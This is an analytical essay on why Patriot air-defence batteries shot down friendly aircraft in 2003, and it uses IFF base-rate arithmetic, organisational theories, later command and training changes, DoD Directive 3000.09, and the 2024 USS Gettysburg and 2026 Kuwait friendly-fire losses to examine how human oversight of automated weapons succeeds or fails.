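After the war, the Pentagon's operational test office described a more demanding test in its 2005 entry on Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. To evaluate a battalion, testers needed simulators that could load real Patriot equipment with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The office wanted the Army to obtain one or two more of these simulators as soon as possible. The simulators would also help train crews, check software fixes and reduce the risk of undiscovered problems.

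The Army already had a flight mission simulator in 1996, and Ash and colleagues planned to rotate crews through it. But the test office asked for enough capacity to load a whole battalion. A live firing range cannot provide that load, because a test there usually involves one or two targets, and no air force would fly hundreds of crewed aircraft past batteries with live missiles.

Simulators present only the situations that someone has programmed. Simulating friendly jets descending without IFF could have exposed the Tornado problem, but simulating ordinary air traffic would not have produced the false tracks seen in Kuwait unless the designers had also modelled interference between radars. The test office's other recommendation was therefore just as important. It advised testing Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with many kinds of aircraft, sensors and weapons, where real equipment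 might interfere in ways nobody had foreseen.

### Three explanations for why the faults persisted

Researchers have explained the shootdowns in three main ways. The first draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen in systems where many parts affect one another in ways operators cannot follow and events move too fast for anyone to step in. The second draws on research into "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Ding looks further back, to how the military buys software. All three explanations rely partly on Hawley's evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another where they agree.

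Hawley says that incidents like the two shootdowns should be seen as normal accidents. The Tornado's loss partly fits that description, because it involved a dead transponder, missing codes, a late communications suite and an unlucky route. But Perrow's theory of normal accidents works best when the parts of a system combine in a way that nobody expected. If testers had already seen Patriot misclassify tracks, the central fault was not a surprise. The crew may also have had more room to act than the theory suggests, since the system would probably have changed the track's label if they had waited briefly.

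Ding concedes in *Machine Failing* that normal accidents theory suits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because developers would have struggled to discover in advance that neighbouring radars could produce false missile tracks. The launch itself is perhaps an even clearer example of the theory, since a safety precaution turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

Ding may concede too much, however. Phantom targets in the 1991 war had given developers reason to look for interference well before 2003, even if they could not have predicted its exact form. By 2 April, crews in Kuwait had also been seeing false tracks for weeks. Perrow's theory can explain the first of these tracks, but the Army had time to respond to them before White's death.

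Researchers who study high-reliability organisations find that safe organisations learn from small failures, defer to experienced people and stay alert to the unexpected. Hawley judges that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Army moved operators out of their jobs before they became truly proficient. He also warns that the standard is hard to reach, because people struggle to stay wary for long and some high-reliability organisations had to build cultures that put them at odds with their parent services.

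This explanation is strongest for the F/A-18 shootdown. Units in Jordan had not passed on their experience of false tracks, and the rules did not visibly change in response to the daily reports from Kuwait. An organisation that learned from small failures would have treated the automatic launch of 22 March as a serious warning. Alpha Battery's decision to wait shows that some officers could exercise the necessary caution.

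The theory explains part of the Tornado shootdown. A more sceptical crew might have held fire for a few seconds, and a more careful battalion might have found another way to deliver the Mode 1 codes. But the unit could not have learned from test results it never received. The misclassification problem began with the people who designed and tested the software, and alertness in the field could only limit the harm.

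Ding argues that the military often develops software using the waterfall model, a fixed sequence from requirements through design and testing to use in the field. Operators give their views near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot and says that programmes rarely have the time or money to redesign. According to Ding, the General Accounting Office had found in the early 1980s that the Army went ahead with producing Patriot even though tests had identified "major problems".

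Ding gives an earlier example of the damage this can do. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. Better contact with the crews might have shown them they were wrong.

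The Tornado fits Ding's account well. Developers had written criteria for missiles from all over the world, and Ding argues that earlier feedback from operators could have shown them the need for software that crews could adapt to the local threat. His account explains how a fault could survive several upgrades after testers had found it, but not why nobody warned the crews. The Army could have added a page to a manual or an exercise to a course at any time, without changing the software. Hawley writes that the Army's own air defence community "acquiesced" in the developers' lack of urgency after 1991, which suggests that users had some opportunity to press for a correction and did not take it.

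Ding treats the Patriot incidents as a single case, reasoning that they should all trace back to the same development problems. This hides an important difference between the two losses. The fault behind the Tornado's loss lay in criteria written years earlier, while the F/A-18's loss probably involved interference that depended on where the Army had placed its radars. Raytheon's staff in Kuwait also heard about the false tracks directly from the soldiers who saw them, so the developers were not short of feedback by then. It came too late for them to redesign the software before 2 April, as Ding's theory would predict, but restricting automatic fire would have required only an order.

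## What a missing IFF reply meant among 41,000 friendly sorties

The Army's need for such an order depended partly on how often friendly aircraft failed to identify themselves. Patriot's software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile. But nearly everything flying over Iraq and Kuwait belonged to the coalition, so most aircraft that didn't reply were probably friendly ones with a fault.

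### Why silence looked hostile

An IFF reply can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, notes in its description of Mode 5, Mode 4's successor, that identifying enemies also requires other techniques. An aircraft that doesn't reply therefore counts as unknown, not hostile.

Patriot classed Nathan White's F/A-18 as unknown before labelling it a missile, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Patriot did not link its own tracks of White and the other pilot to the AWACS track that showed them as friendly.

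A missing IFF reply carried more weight when the software was deciding whether a track was a missile. Treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy makes sense in a war with many enemy aircraft. If half of all aircraft were hostile and 1 per cent of the friendly ones failed to reply, about 99 per cent of silent aircraft would be hostile. Over Iraq, though, nearly all aircraft were friendly. *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, as saying that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British".

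Training made it harder for crews to recognise that a missing reply might be a fault. Government Executive describes a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre said that tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skills in following all other air traffic had "atrophied". An officer who first notices a jet as a missile symbol, rather than after watching it for several minutes, has no reason to suspect a fault when it fails to reply.

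A missing reply has at least five possible explanations, which look much the same on a battery's display.

| Explanation | Why there is no reply | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft or missile | It has no coalition transponder | Its origin, its later path or another sensor |
| Failed transponder | It has lost power, as ZG710's probably had, or too many queries have overloaded it | A record of earlier replies |
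| Missing or wrong codes | The aircraft or the battery does not have the current code | Silence from many aircraft at once, if the fault is in the battery |
| Failed interrogation | The interrogator is faulty, or something blocks or jams the signal | A query from another place |
| No object | The radar is following a false track | A second sensor that is not subject to the same interference |

### Mode 4's record

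The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war and listed this first among the shortfalls behind the fratricides. It added that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same problem. Its public summary gives no failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1% or 10% of friendly aircraft failed to reply.

The Army briefing was equally critical, describing electronic identification as having "low reliability" and reporting that crews had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises and tests in Southwest Asia. It also cited "too many points of failure", including aircraft transponders that jammed when they received too many queries.

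Patriot had also picked the wrong targets in exercises before the war. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said the system had targeted friendly aircraft twice during a joint evaluation in March 2000. In April 2002, less than a year before the invasion, another exercise produced "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces". The spokesperson did not say whether IFF had failed in either exercise, so the exercises are better evidence of a problem with Patriot's identification as a whole than with Mode 4.

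The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support for a lasting repair. Coyle suggested this was because the Pentagon had never seen IFF as an important purchase, the way it saw large, highly visible weapons programmes. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes this explanation from the newsletter Inside Defense. Patriot batteries also depended on transponders that the Air Force, the Navy and the RAF maintained, and none of these services could fix the whole system alone.

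Both the Board and the Army briefing also recommended protecting aircraft by procedure, for example with safe corridors for aircraft returning from missions. Such corridors do not depend on a transponder, but crews have to know where they are. A US Air Force report from April 2003, *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By The Numbers*, estimates that the air operations centre managed 1,200 airspace control measures a day. A battery without a data link, like the one that shot down the Tornado, would have struggled to keep up. The briefing therefore stated that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Better transponders have not been enough by themselves either. CAPSS describes a later case in which a US cruiser fired on two returning Navy jets although everyone involved had Mode 5.

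### How much friendly traffic there was

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries. It concluded that the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot "were in the millions", so even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide. The Board may have multiplied the two counts, which gives 2.46 million, but no battery saw every flight. The U.S. Army (2004) gives a lower count of 54 batteries, which served in eight countries.

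The Air Force report lists 41,404 sorties in the 720 hours from 19 March. It leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters, so the true total was higher. Some sorties were more likely than others to resemble a missile. Adding up the report's categories shows that fighters flew about half of the listed sorties, while tankers and transport aircraft flew about 40 per cent.

In the same period, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or one for about every 4,600 friendly sorties. The Board gives this ratio as "4,000-to-1". It compares sorties with missile engagements, although McCarthy describes it as a ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and counting all of them lowers the ratio to at most about 1,800 to 1. There is no meaningful ratio for anti-radiation missiles, because Iraq apparently fired none.

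### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label is correct, based on how common real threats are and how often harmless objects get the same label. The following example applies it to a track with no IFF reply that meets the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, including that the number of flights that passed a Patriot battery equals the Board's total.

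- Assumed number of friendly sorties within view of a battery: 41,000.
- Assumed share of them that do not reply to IFF: 1 per cent.
- Assumed share that fly a profile meeting the missile criteria: 1 in 1,000.
- Assumed relationship between silence and profile: none, so the two shares can be multiplied.
- Assumed chance that the software labels a real anti-radiation missile correctly: 100 per cent.
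- Assumed number of hostile anti-radiation missiles expected during the war: either 0.01 or 1.

The expected number of friendly aircraft that receive the missile label is

41,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.41.

If *h* is the expected number of hostile missiles, the chance that a labelled track is hostile is

*h* ÷ (*h* + 0.41).

If intelligence officers expect 0.01 hostile missiles during the war, or one in a hundred such wars, the chance that the track is hostile is 0.01 ÷ 0.42, or about 2 per cent. If they expect one hostile missile during the war, the chance is 1 ÷ 1.41, or about 71 per cent. The radar data, software and display symbol are the same in both cases, so a crew cannot tell from the screen which threat estimate applies.

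The result also depends on the number of false labels. The Tornado was following published procedures for returning to base, so a profile that met the criteria may have been much more common than 1 in 1,000. If that share were 1 in 100, or if 10 per cent of aircraft were silent, the expected number of false labels would be 4.1 instead of 0.41.

| Hostile missiles expected (assumed) | Chance a labelled track is hostile, with 0.41 false labels expected | The same, with 4.1 false labels expected |
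|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 20% |
| 10 | 96% | 71% |

Even with 0.41 false labels expected during the war, the chance of at least one would be roughly one in three. On these assumptions, the misclassification of the Tornado was unlucky but not extraordinary.

A crew might still reasonably fire at a track that is probably friendly if losing the battery would be much worse than losing the aircraft. In the example, at 0.01 expected missiles, the labelled tracks include 41 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile. If firing always stops a real missile and holding fire always lets it hit, firing makes sense only when the missile would do more than 41 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. At one expected missile, firing makes sense even if the missile would do only half as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

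The lower threat estimate seems closer to what commanders knew in March 2003. The Air Force report rated the overall operational capability of Iraqi aviation as low, although Iraq had about 325 combat aircraft. The coalition itself fired 408 HARMs, one of which hit a Patriot radar the day after the Tornado's loss. An estimate that counts every dangerous missile, not just Iraqi ones, must therefore be at least one for the whole war. Coordinating with the pilots who carried HARMs would have removed much of that danger.

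### Where the independence assumption could fail

The calculation multiplies the share of silent aircraft by the share with a missile-like profile, which is valid only if silent aircraft are no more likely than others to fly such a profile. Overloaded transponders are a reason to doubt this, because queries are likely to be most frequent around busy bases, where many units check the same aircraft and where aircraft descend. If one aircraft in ten fails to reply during its descent, the right-hand column of the table applies, even if only 1 per cent of aircraft are silent over the whole war.

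Faults can also cluster in a single battery. A battery that has loaded the wrong code will get no valid reply from any aircraft in that mode, so close to 100 per cent of aircraft will appear silent to it, while crews at neighbouring batteries notice nothing wrong. Its crew would learn very little from an average for the whole force. Electronic interference could have a similar effect, because it might both block replies and distort the radar's measurements.

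Repeated observations of one aircraft are not separate tests. A jet with a dead transponder answers none of the batteries it passes while the fault lasts, so ten unanswered queries are not ten times as much evidence that it is hostile. They do increase the number of crews who might fire on it.

The 1 per cent in the example already accounts for the missing reply, so a crew could not count the silence again to raise the 2 per cent figure.

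The example needs changes to apply to the F/A-18. If the radar was following a false track, the relevant figure was how many false ballistic tracks the radars produced, not how many aircraft did not reply to IFF.

### Eighteen per cent, 25 per cent and 99.8 per cent

The best-known error rate for Patriot in 2003 is 18 per cent, which Hawley gives as two fratricides in eleven engagements by US units. That rate led Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, to ask for Hawley's study. The Defense Science Board counts the F-16 incident near Najaf as a third fratricide incident involving Patriot. Including it gives 3 in 12, or 25 per cent, a rate the Board does not publish. This higher rate mixes two kinds of event, because the F-16 fired on the battery but there is no evidence that the battery fired on the F-16. The 2 in 11 figure is therefore a better measure of how often Patriot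 fired at the wrong target.

If the log that Riggs quoted is accurate, a battery also launched at a false track on 22 March. Adding that launch to Hawley's eleven firings also gives 3 in 12 that were not at enemy missiles. The Army seems to have counted at least fifteen volleys, since the Board's list of briefings includes one called "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", but some of these may have been second shots at the same target. Counting individual missiles would change the rate too, since Boese reports that Patriot batteries used four PAC-3s against two Iraqi missiles.

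Defenders of the system preferred to compare the losses with the total number of flights. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* quotes one as saying that 99.8 per cent of the more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April had not been engaged by their own side. Two losses in 15,800 would make it 99.99 per cent. Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that Patriot was supposed to be defending against missiles, not aircraft. The figure gives pilots the average risk of a flight, but it is weak evidence about the software, because most of those flights may never have come close to meeting the missile criteria.

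None of these rates measures the chance that a given classification was wrong, because that calculation requires the total number of tracks the software labelled as missiles, including those that crews decided not to engage. Riggs counted hundreds of false tracks, nearly all of which ended without a launch. The share of wrong labels could therefore have been far higher than 18 per cent, with crews catching most of the errors before firing.

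The 18 per cent error rate also combines two very different labels. The only known firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed a friendly aircraft. Of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in Hawley's count, one was a mistake. Neither sample is large enough to support a prediction. Even with both labels combined and the eleven engagements treated as independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence range for the underlying error rate is about 2 to 52 per cent.

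## Changes after 2003 and the friendly-fire losses that followed

Eleven engagements were too few to show how often Patriot mislabelled aircraft, but after three deaths commanders could not wait for a better estimate. Their quickest remedy was to remove Patriot units' authority to decide when to fire. Changes to transponders, data links, training and policy took longer. Most of these changes gave someone a warning that had been missing in 2003, but they also took time, required money or reduced protection against real missiles.

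### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

According to Hawley, after the F/A-18's loss the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority approved that particular shot. Under this rule, the crew who shot down the Tornado could not have fired based only on a missile symbol and a missing IFF reply. They would have had to ask permission through a radio relay, and would probably have run out of time before anyone answered.

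The order required someone with access to the wider air picture to agree to the shot, though the battery's crew still could not see that picture. Air Force controllers could draw on AWACS tracks and the published return routes. They could also ask about HARMs more easily, since coalition aircraft carried them.

The order offered less certain protection against a repeat of Nathan White's death, because a controller who knew a friendly jet was nearby might still have approved a shot at the supposed missile.

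A crew facing a FROG-7 rocket had about 90 seconds in all, and the order required it to get approval from another service's headquarters within that time. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No battery launched again during the war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned whether approvals would have come in time. The absence of further shootdowns is only modest evidence that the order worked, because the fighting was also winding down.

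The order may not have reached every unit at once. According to Riggs's sources, officers in one battery believed on 3 April that they still had authority to fire at the fifteen missiles on their screens.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot, a rule that had begun as an emergency measure. Because the rule applied to every track, whether or not it looked unusual, it was not a halt condition in the sense used here. It relied on the controller to notice when something was wrong.

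### British changes to the IFF check and the cockpit warning

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence published five of them. The Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, added three more, two of which dealt with the Tornado's silent transponder. He wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, in which the controller sends a challenge and confirms the reply. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that every kind of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning.

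These two measures cover different parts of a flight. The check after take-off tests the whole exchange over the air, including the codes, so it can catch a code error that a ground test using the same freshly loaded codes might miss. But it shows only that the transponder worked at that moment. The cockpit warning could reveal a fault that begins an hour later, but it might not detect a wrong code in equipment that otherwise works.

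The check takes controllers and aircrew some time on every flight, and someone must decide what to do with an aircraft that fails. At the illustrative 1 per cent failure rate used earlier, the 41,404 coalition sorties in 2003 would have given controllers about 14 such aircraft a day. Each would have had to turn back or fly under the procedures for aircraft without IFF. The board had found the instructions on those procedures misleading, so a warning light would have been of limited use until someone rewrote the instructions.

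Neither measure would have given the Patriot crew any information directly. They also would not have revealed that the battery had no Mode 1 codes, because a controller's interrogator can work perfectly while a battery's does not. The board's other published recommendations included research into how the Tornado's IFF failed and closer co-ordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations.

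Britain had little power over the contributory factors that concerned Patriot. The board could only recommend that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the United States did. In May 2004 the Ministry wrote that it was implementing the recommendations. It did not later report publicly whether every Tornado had received the new warning.

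### Shared sensor data and more operator control

The Defense Science Board wanted batteries to receive the information they needed when another part of the coalition already had it. On 2 April, for example, AWACS was tracking White's aircraft as friendly while a Patriot battalion prepared to fire. The Board warned that people tended to assume air defence systems routinely shared data and matched their targets. It thought the military was "a long way from that vision" because it lacked the links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design.

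Some of the obstacles may have been rules rather than equipment. The Board's list of briefings includes one by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses about a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and about limits that Defense Department regulations placed on track correlation. The briefing's title suggests that better radios alone would not have solved the problem, though it does not show how those rules affected Patriot.

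For the long term, the Board put its hopes in the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a programme shared with European firms. MEADS was to have close links to other air defence systems and three radars per battery, with coverage in all directions. Patriot was to become MEADS by about 2015. The Board expected a difficult transition and advised the Army to keep Patriot in good order in the meantime. This advice proved sound, because the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. The Army instead pursued the Integrated Battle Command System, a network meant to let launchers use tracks from radars other than their own. It reached full-rate production in 2023.

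Sharing data over a network can also spread mistakes. The crews near Karbala became more confident when a second battery reported the same missile. A network that combined data from many sensors without showing the source of each detection could produce more of this false agreement. Showing the operator which sensors had independently detected an object would reduce the risk but clutter the display.

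The Board's second remedy was to give operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. Greater control lets an unsure crew hold fire without first having to stop the computer, but it gives the crew no new evidence about a track.

Slower decisions could also let missiles through. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. It expected future wars to be harder, with batteries engaging aircraft and missiles at the same time. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, told SpaceNews in 2005 that he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. He thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

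Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the same publication that operators could probably have more say without adding too much time. He also suggested that commanders tell crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them. This inexpensive change would have given a crew expecting a pair of Tornados back before three in the morning a reason to doubt a missile symbol on the same route. But the list would be hard to keep current, especially for a battery without a data link, and the crew would still have to check that a track was the expected aircraft.

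Raytheon's spokesman drew a different lesson, saying the Board's report validated that the system had performed as designed. That may be true of the equipment, but it could still have been operating outside the conditions for which it was validated. The Board had found that Patriot's operating philosophy and software seemed a poor match for the conditions of the war.

### Training crews to question a label

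In the email that led to Hawley's study, Major General Vane asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army Research Laboratory took up the question in what became the Patriot Vigilance Project, which Hawley led.

Hawley answered that nobody can stay highly alert for that long while nothing happens, and that any plan that depends on it is unrealistic. In his view, the panic came from operators scrambling to work out what was happening after the computer had been running the battle without them. He concluded that the Army had never accepted that supervising an automated system is a different job from controlling one by hand.

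The Army changed its training after the shootdowns. According to Hawley, instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system to check a track's classification and identity. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions higher in the chain of command. Hawley thought the most important change might be that the Army now accepted that the system was not always right.

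When operators query a label, they mostly get information that the console already holds, such as the detailed data that the tactical director apparently did not call up on 2 April. The answer comes from the same radar and computer as the label, so a query can reveal that a jet has been mislabelled, but not that a track with a missile's apparent speed is a ghost.

Questioning the automation also takes time, and crews can overdo it. Hawley warns that operators who trust the system too little may overrule or delay it when many missiles arrive at once. He therefore wants crews to adjust their trust to the situation, learning through experience where the system is reliable and where its output needs checking. This takes long practice on difficult cases, which simulators do not always provide because the extreme situations that most need a skilled operator are the hardest to reproduce.

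Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that most of its changes were additions to older courses. It had not adopted the new approaches he and others had recommended.

Hawley's most worrying observation was that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when a test went "off-script" and presented operators with something they had not seen or trained for. He does not name the tests or say how often the incidents occurred, and he was describing Patriot as of 2017. But the pattern fits the way the Army had changed its courses, since crews who have practised the Tornado and F/A-18 cases may recognise those cases without getting better at recognising new ones.

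### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its general policy on automated weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised edition in January 2023. The directive covers far more than air defence, but one of its design requirements resembles a halt condition. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time frame, geographic area and other operational limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

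This requirement could have stopped either shootdown only if the limits had covered more than time and place. Both engagements were brief and took place in the area the batteries were defending, so a battery whose computer mislabeled a Tornado as a missile could destroy it without exceeding those limits. The limits would also have needed to include conditions such as a working data link, a full set of IFF codes or a minimum amount of independent evidence. The directive allows such limits but does not list them.

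Other parts of the directive are more directly relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. It requires realistic testing, and training that teaches operators a system's limits. It also requires controls to provide clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An order to bring launchers to ready that caused an immediate launch would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear procedures.

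The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but is designed so that a person can step in before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to the first and its automatic mode to the second. If the log that Riggs quoted is accurate, a battery's operators were nominally supervising it on 22 March 2003 but had too little time to override it before it fired.

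The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or very large attacks, but these systems must still meet the requirements for testing, training and design. The exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but is less suited to a Patriot battalion covering an army on the move with friendly aircraft passing overhead.

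Hawley doubts that rules of this kind change much in practice. He writes that the law had required "positive human control" of air defence systems for about 20 years, but that nobody had clearly defined the term and officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. The law he cites concerns strategic defences against ballistic missiles early in their flight, so it probably did not apply to Patriot. His point about practice does not depend on the law, since he argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew works as though nobody were supervising it.

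### The Super Hornet shot down by USS Gettysburg

A friendly-fire loss in the Red Sea involved a different weapon that had several of these remedies. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed one jet after its two crew had ejected. The second passed within one or two plane lengths of the other, which landed safely. The ship's Aegis system had several sources of information about aircraft, and the ship's captain decided to fire.

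The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both describe it in detail. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing at the carrier group. The table combines the two accounts of what might have identified the jets.

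| Cue | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF reply | The ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks and did not always display Mode 5 replies |
| Link 16, the data network that ships and jets share | Down for about three hours that evening and degraded in the preceding weeks |
| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the firing, so that a helicopter could land |
| E-2D airborne radar aircraft | On station, but with radar problems |
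| Count of returning aircraft | Observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed |
| Tag on the ship's tracks | "Unknown" for both jets, instead of "friendly" |

In 2003 the Tornado's transponder did not reply, but in this later case the main fault was on the interrogating ship. A check after take-off with a different controller, or a warning light in the cockpit, would not have revealed the ship's fault. Even Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, does not help a crew whose equipment fails to display the reply.

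The network had the same weakness. Link 16 should have carried the jets' own position reports, and it had come back about two hours before the shooting. But the investigation found an "expectation and false belief" among the crew that both Link 16 and IFF were working properly, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 knew that they had no data link. The false belief made a track without a friendly reply look much more suspicious than it should have.

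Several of the sailors who manned the consoles told investigators that the IFF failed often, but this information did not travel properly up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the malfunction. That fault was the most useful anomaly signal of the night. Neither detailed account describes a rule that tightened the conditions for firing when IFF was unreliable.

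More human control was not enough to prevent this accident either. The captain, rather than a computer firing by default, decided to shoot. Moving the decision to a higher authority, as the Air Force had done with Patriot, would have been awkward because Gettysburg was itself in charge of air defence for the carrier's group. Yet the ship was not well informed about who was flying. It had worked with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the night's strikes.

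The ship had several chances to stop firing. According to TWZ, about a minute separated the two engagements, and somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A lawyer with the carrier's group saw friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ says people on the ship ignored or did not hear the calls for a ceasefire. The second crew survived because the missile missed. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

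This gave Gettysburg's crew more time to react than the tactical director near Karbala, who had perhaps ten seconds after launch. Gettysburg's first launch came early enough that its result could have prevented the second, but nobody gave an order based on the warning in time.

Task & Purpose quotes the investigation's finding that the loss "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". The investigators held the captain responsible, and the Navy had relieved him in January 2025. The investigators judged his decision against all the information available to him, including faults he had been in a position to understand and deal with. That is fairer than expecting him to recognize within seconds that a display was misleading, though its fairness depends on how much his crew had told him.

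U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The Navy's short account leaves out the equipment, including the IFF failure, just as Central Command's 2004 statement on the Tornado left out Patriot's missile criteria.

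One senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Another told reporters that correcting faults in Aegis since the incident had cost more than $55 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The faults went uncorrected until more than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat, which exposed the limits of the conditions for which the system had been validated.

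### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning local time on 2 March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation.

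The official phrase "air defenses" did not establish that a Patriot was to blame for the F-15E friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), early blame fell on surface-to-air systems, but the phrase could also include a fighter on patrol. People may suspect a Patriot because Kuwait operates the system and because of what happened there in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) claimed a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame, but gave no evidence for it.

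Most of the published evidence suggests that a fighter shot down the F-15s. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 mistakenly launched three missiles at the jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from people familiar with the matter. The Journal and the magazine both relied on unnamed sources, who may have been the same people or have seen the same early report.

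TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* argues that the damage to one of the F-15Es also fits an attack by another aircraft. All six crew members survived, which TWZ thought more likely if small missiles had struck from behind. This is an analyst's inference from limited evidence, and TWZ could not confirm the newspaper's report.

Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service listed all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the losses were friendly fire, but not that a Patriot system caused them.

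Little is public about the identification cues. NDTV reports that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air defence mission should interrogate an aircraft first, and that a missing reply would not justify an attack unless the aircraft also showed hostile intent. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft, especially one that was not manoeuvring aggressively.

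His rule would have protected ZG710 too, but only until Patriot's software labelled it a missile, because that label counted as hostile intent. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired on the F-15Es, he may have been able to look at them first, which a Patriot crew cannot do from inside a shelter. It is not known whether he was close enough to recognise them. Kuwaiti forces were also on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before.

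The chances to stop the attack are equally unclear. If one pilot launched three missiles, he or a controller might have recognised the mistake in the interval between launches, however short. The F-15E crews may have been unable to help. TWZ points out that a heat-seeking missile would have given them no warning before it exploded, unless the attacker had also used radar to aim it. Even a radar warning might not have alarmed them, because Kuwaiti fighters were already in the area hunting drones. Over the Red Sea, by contrast, the Super Hornet crews watched the missile turn towards them. The investigation that Central Command announced will have to establish how long the interval over Kuwait lasted and whether anyone used the radio during it.

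## Which signals could have halted each engagement

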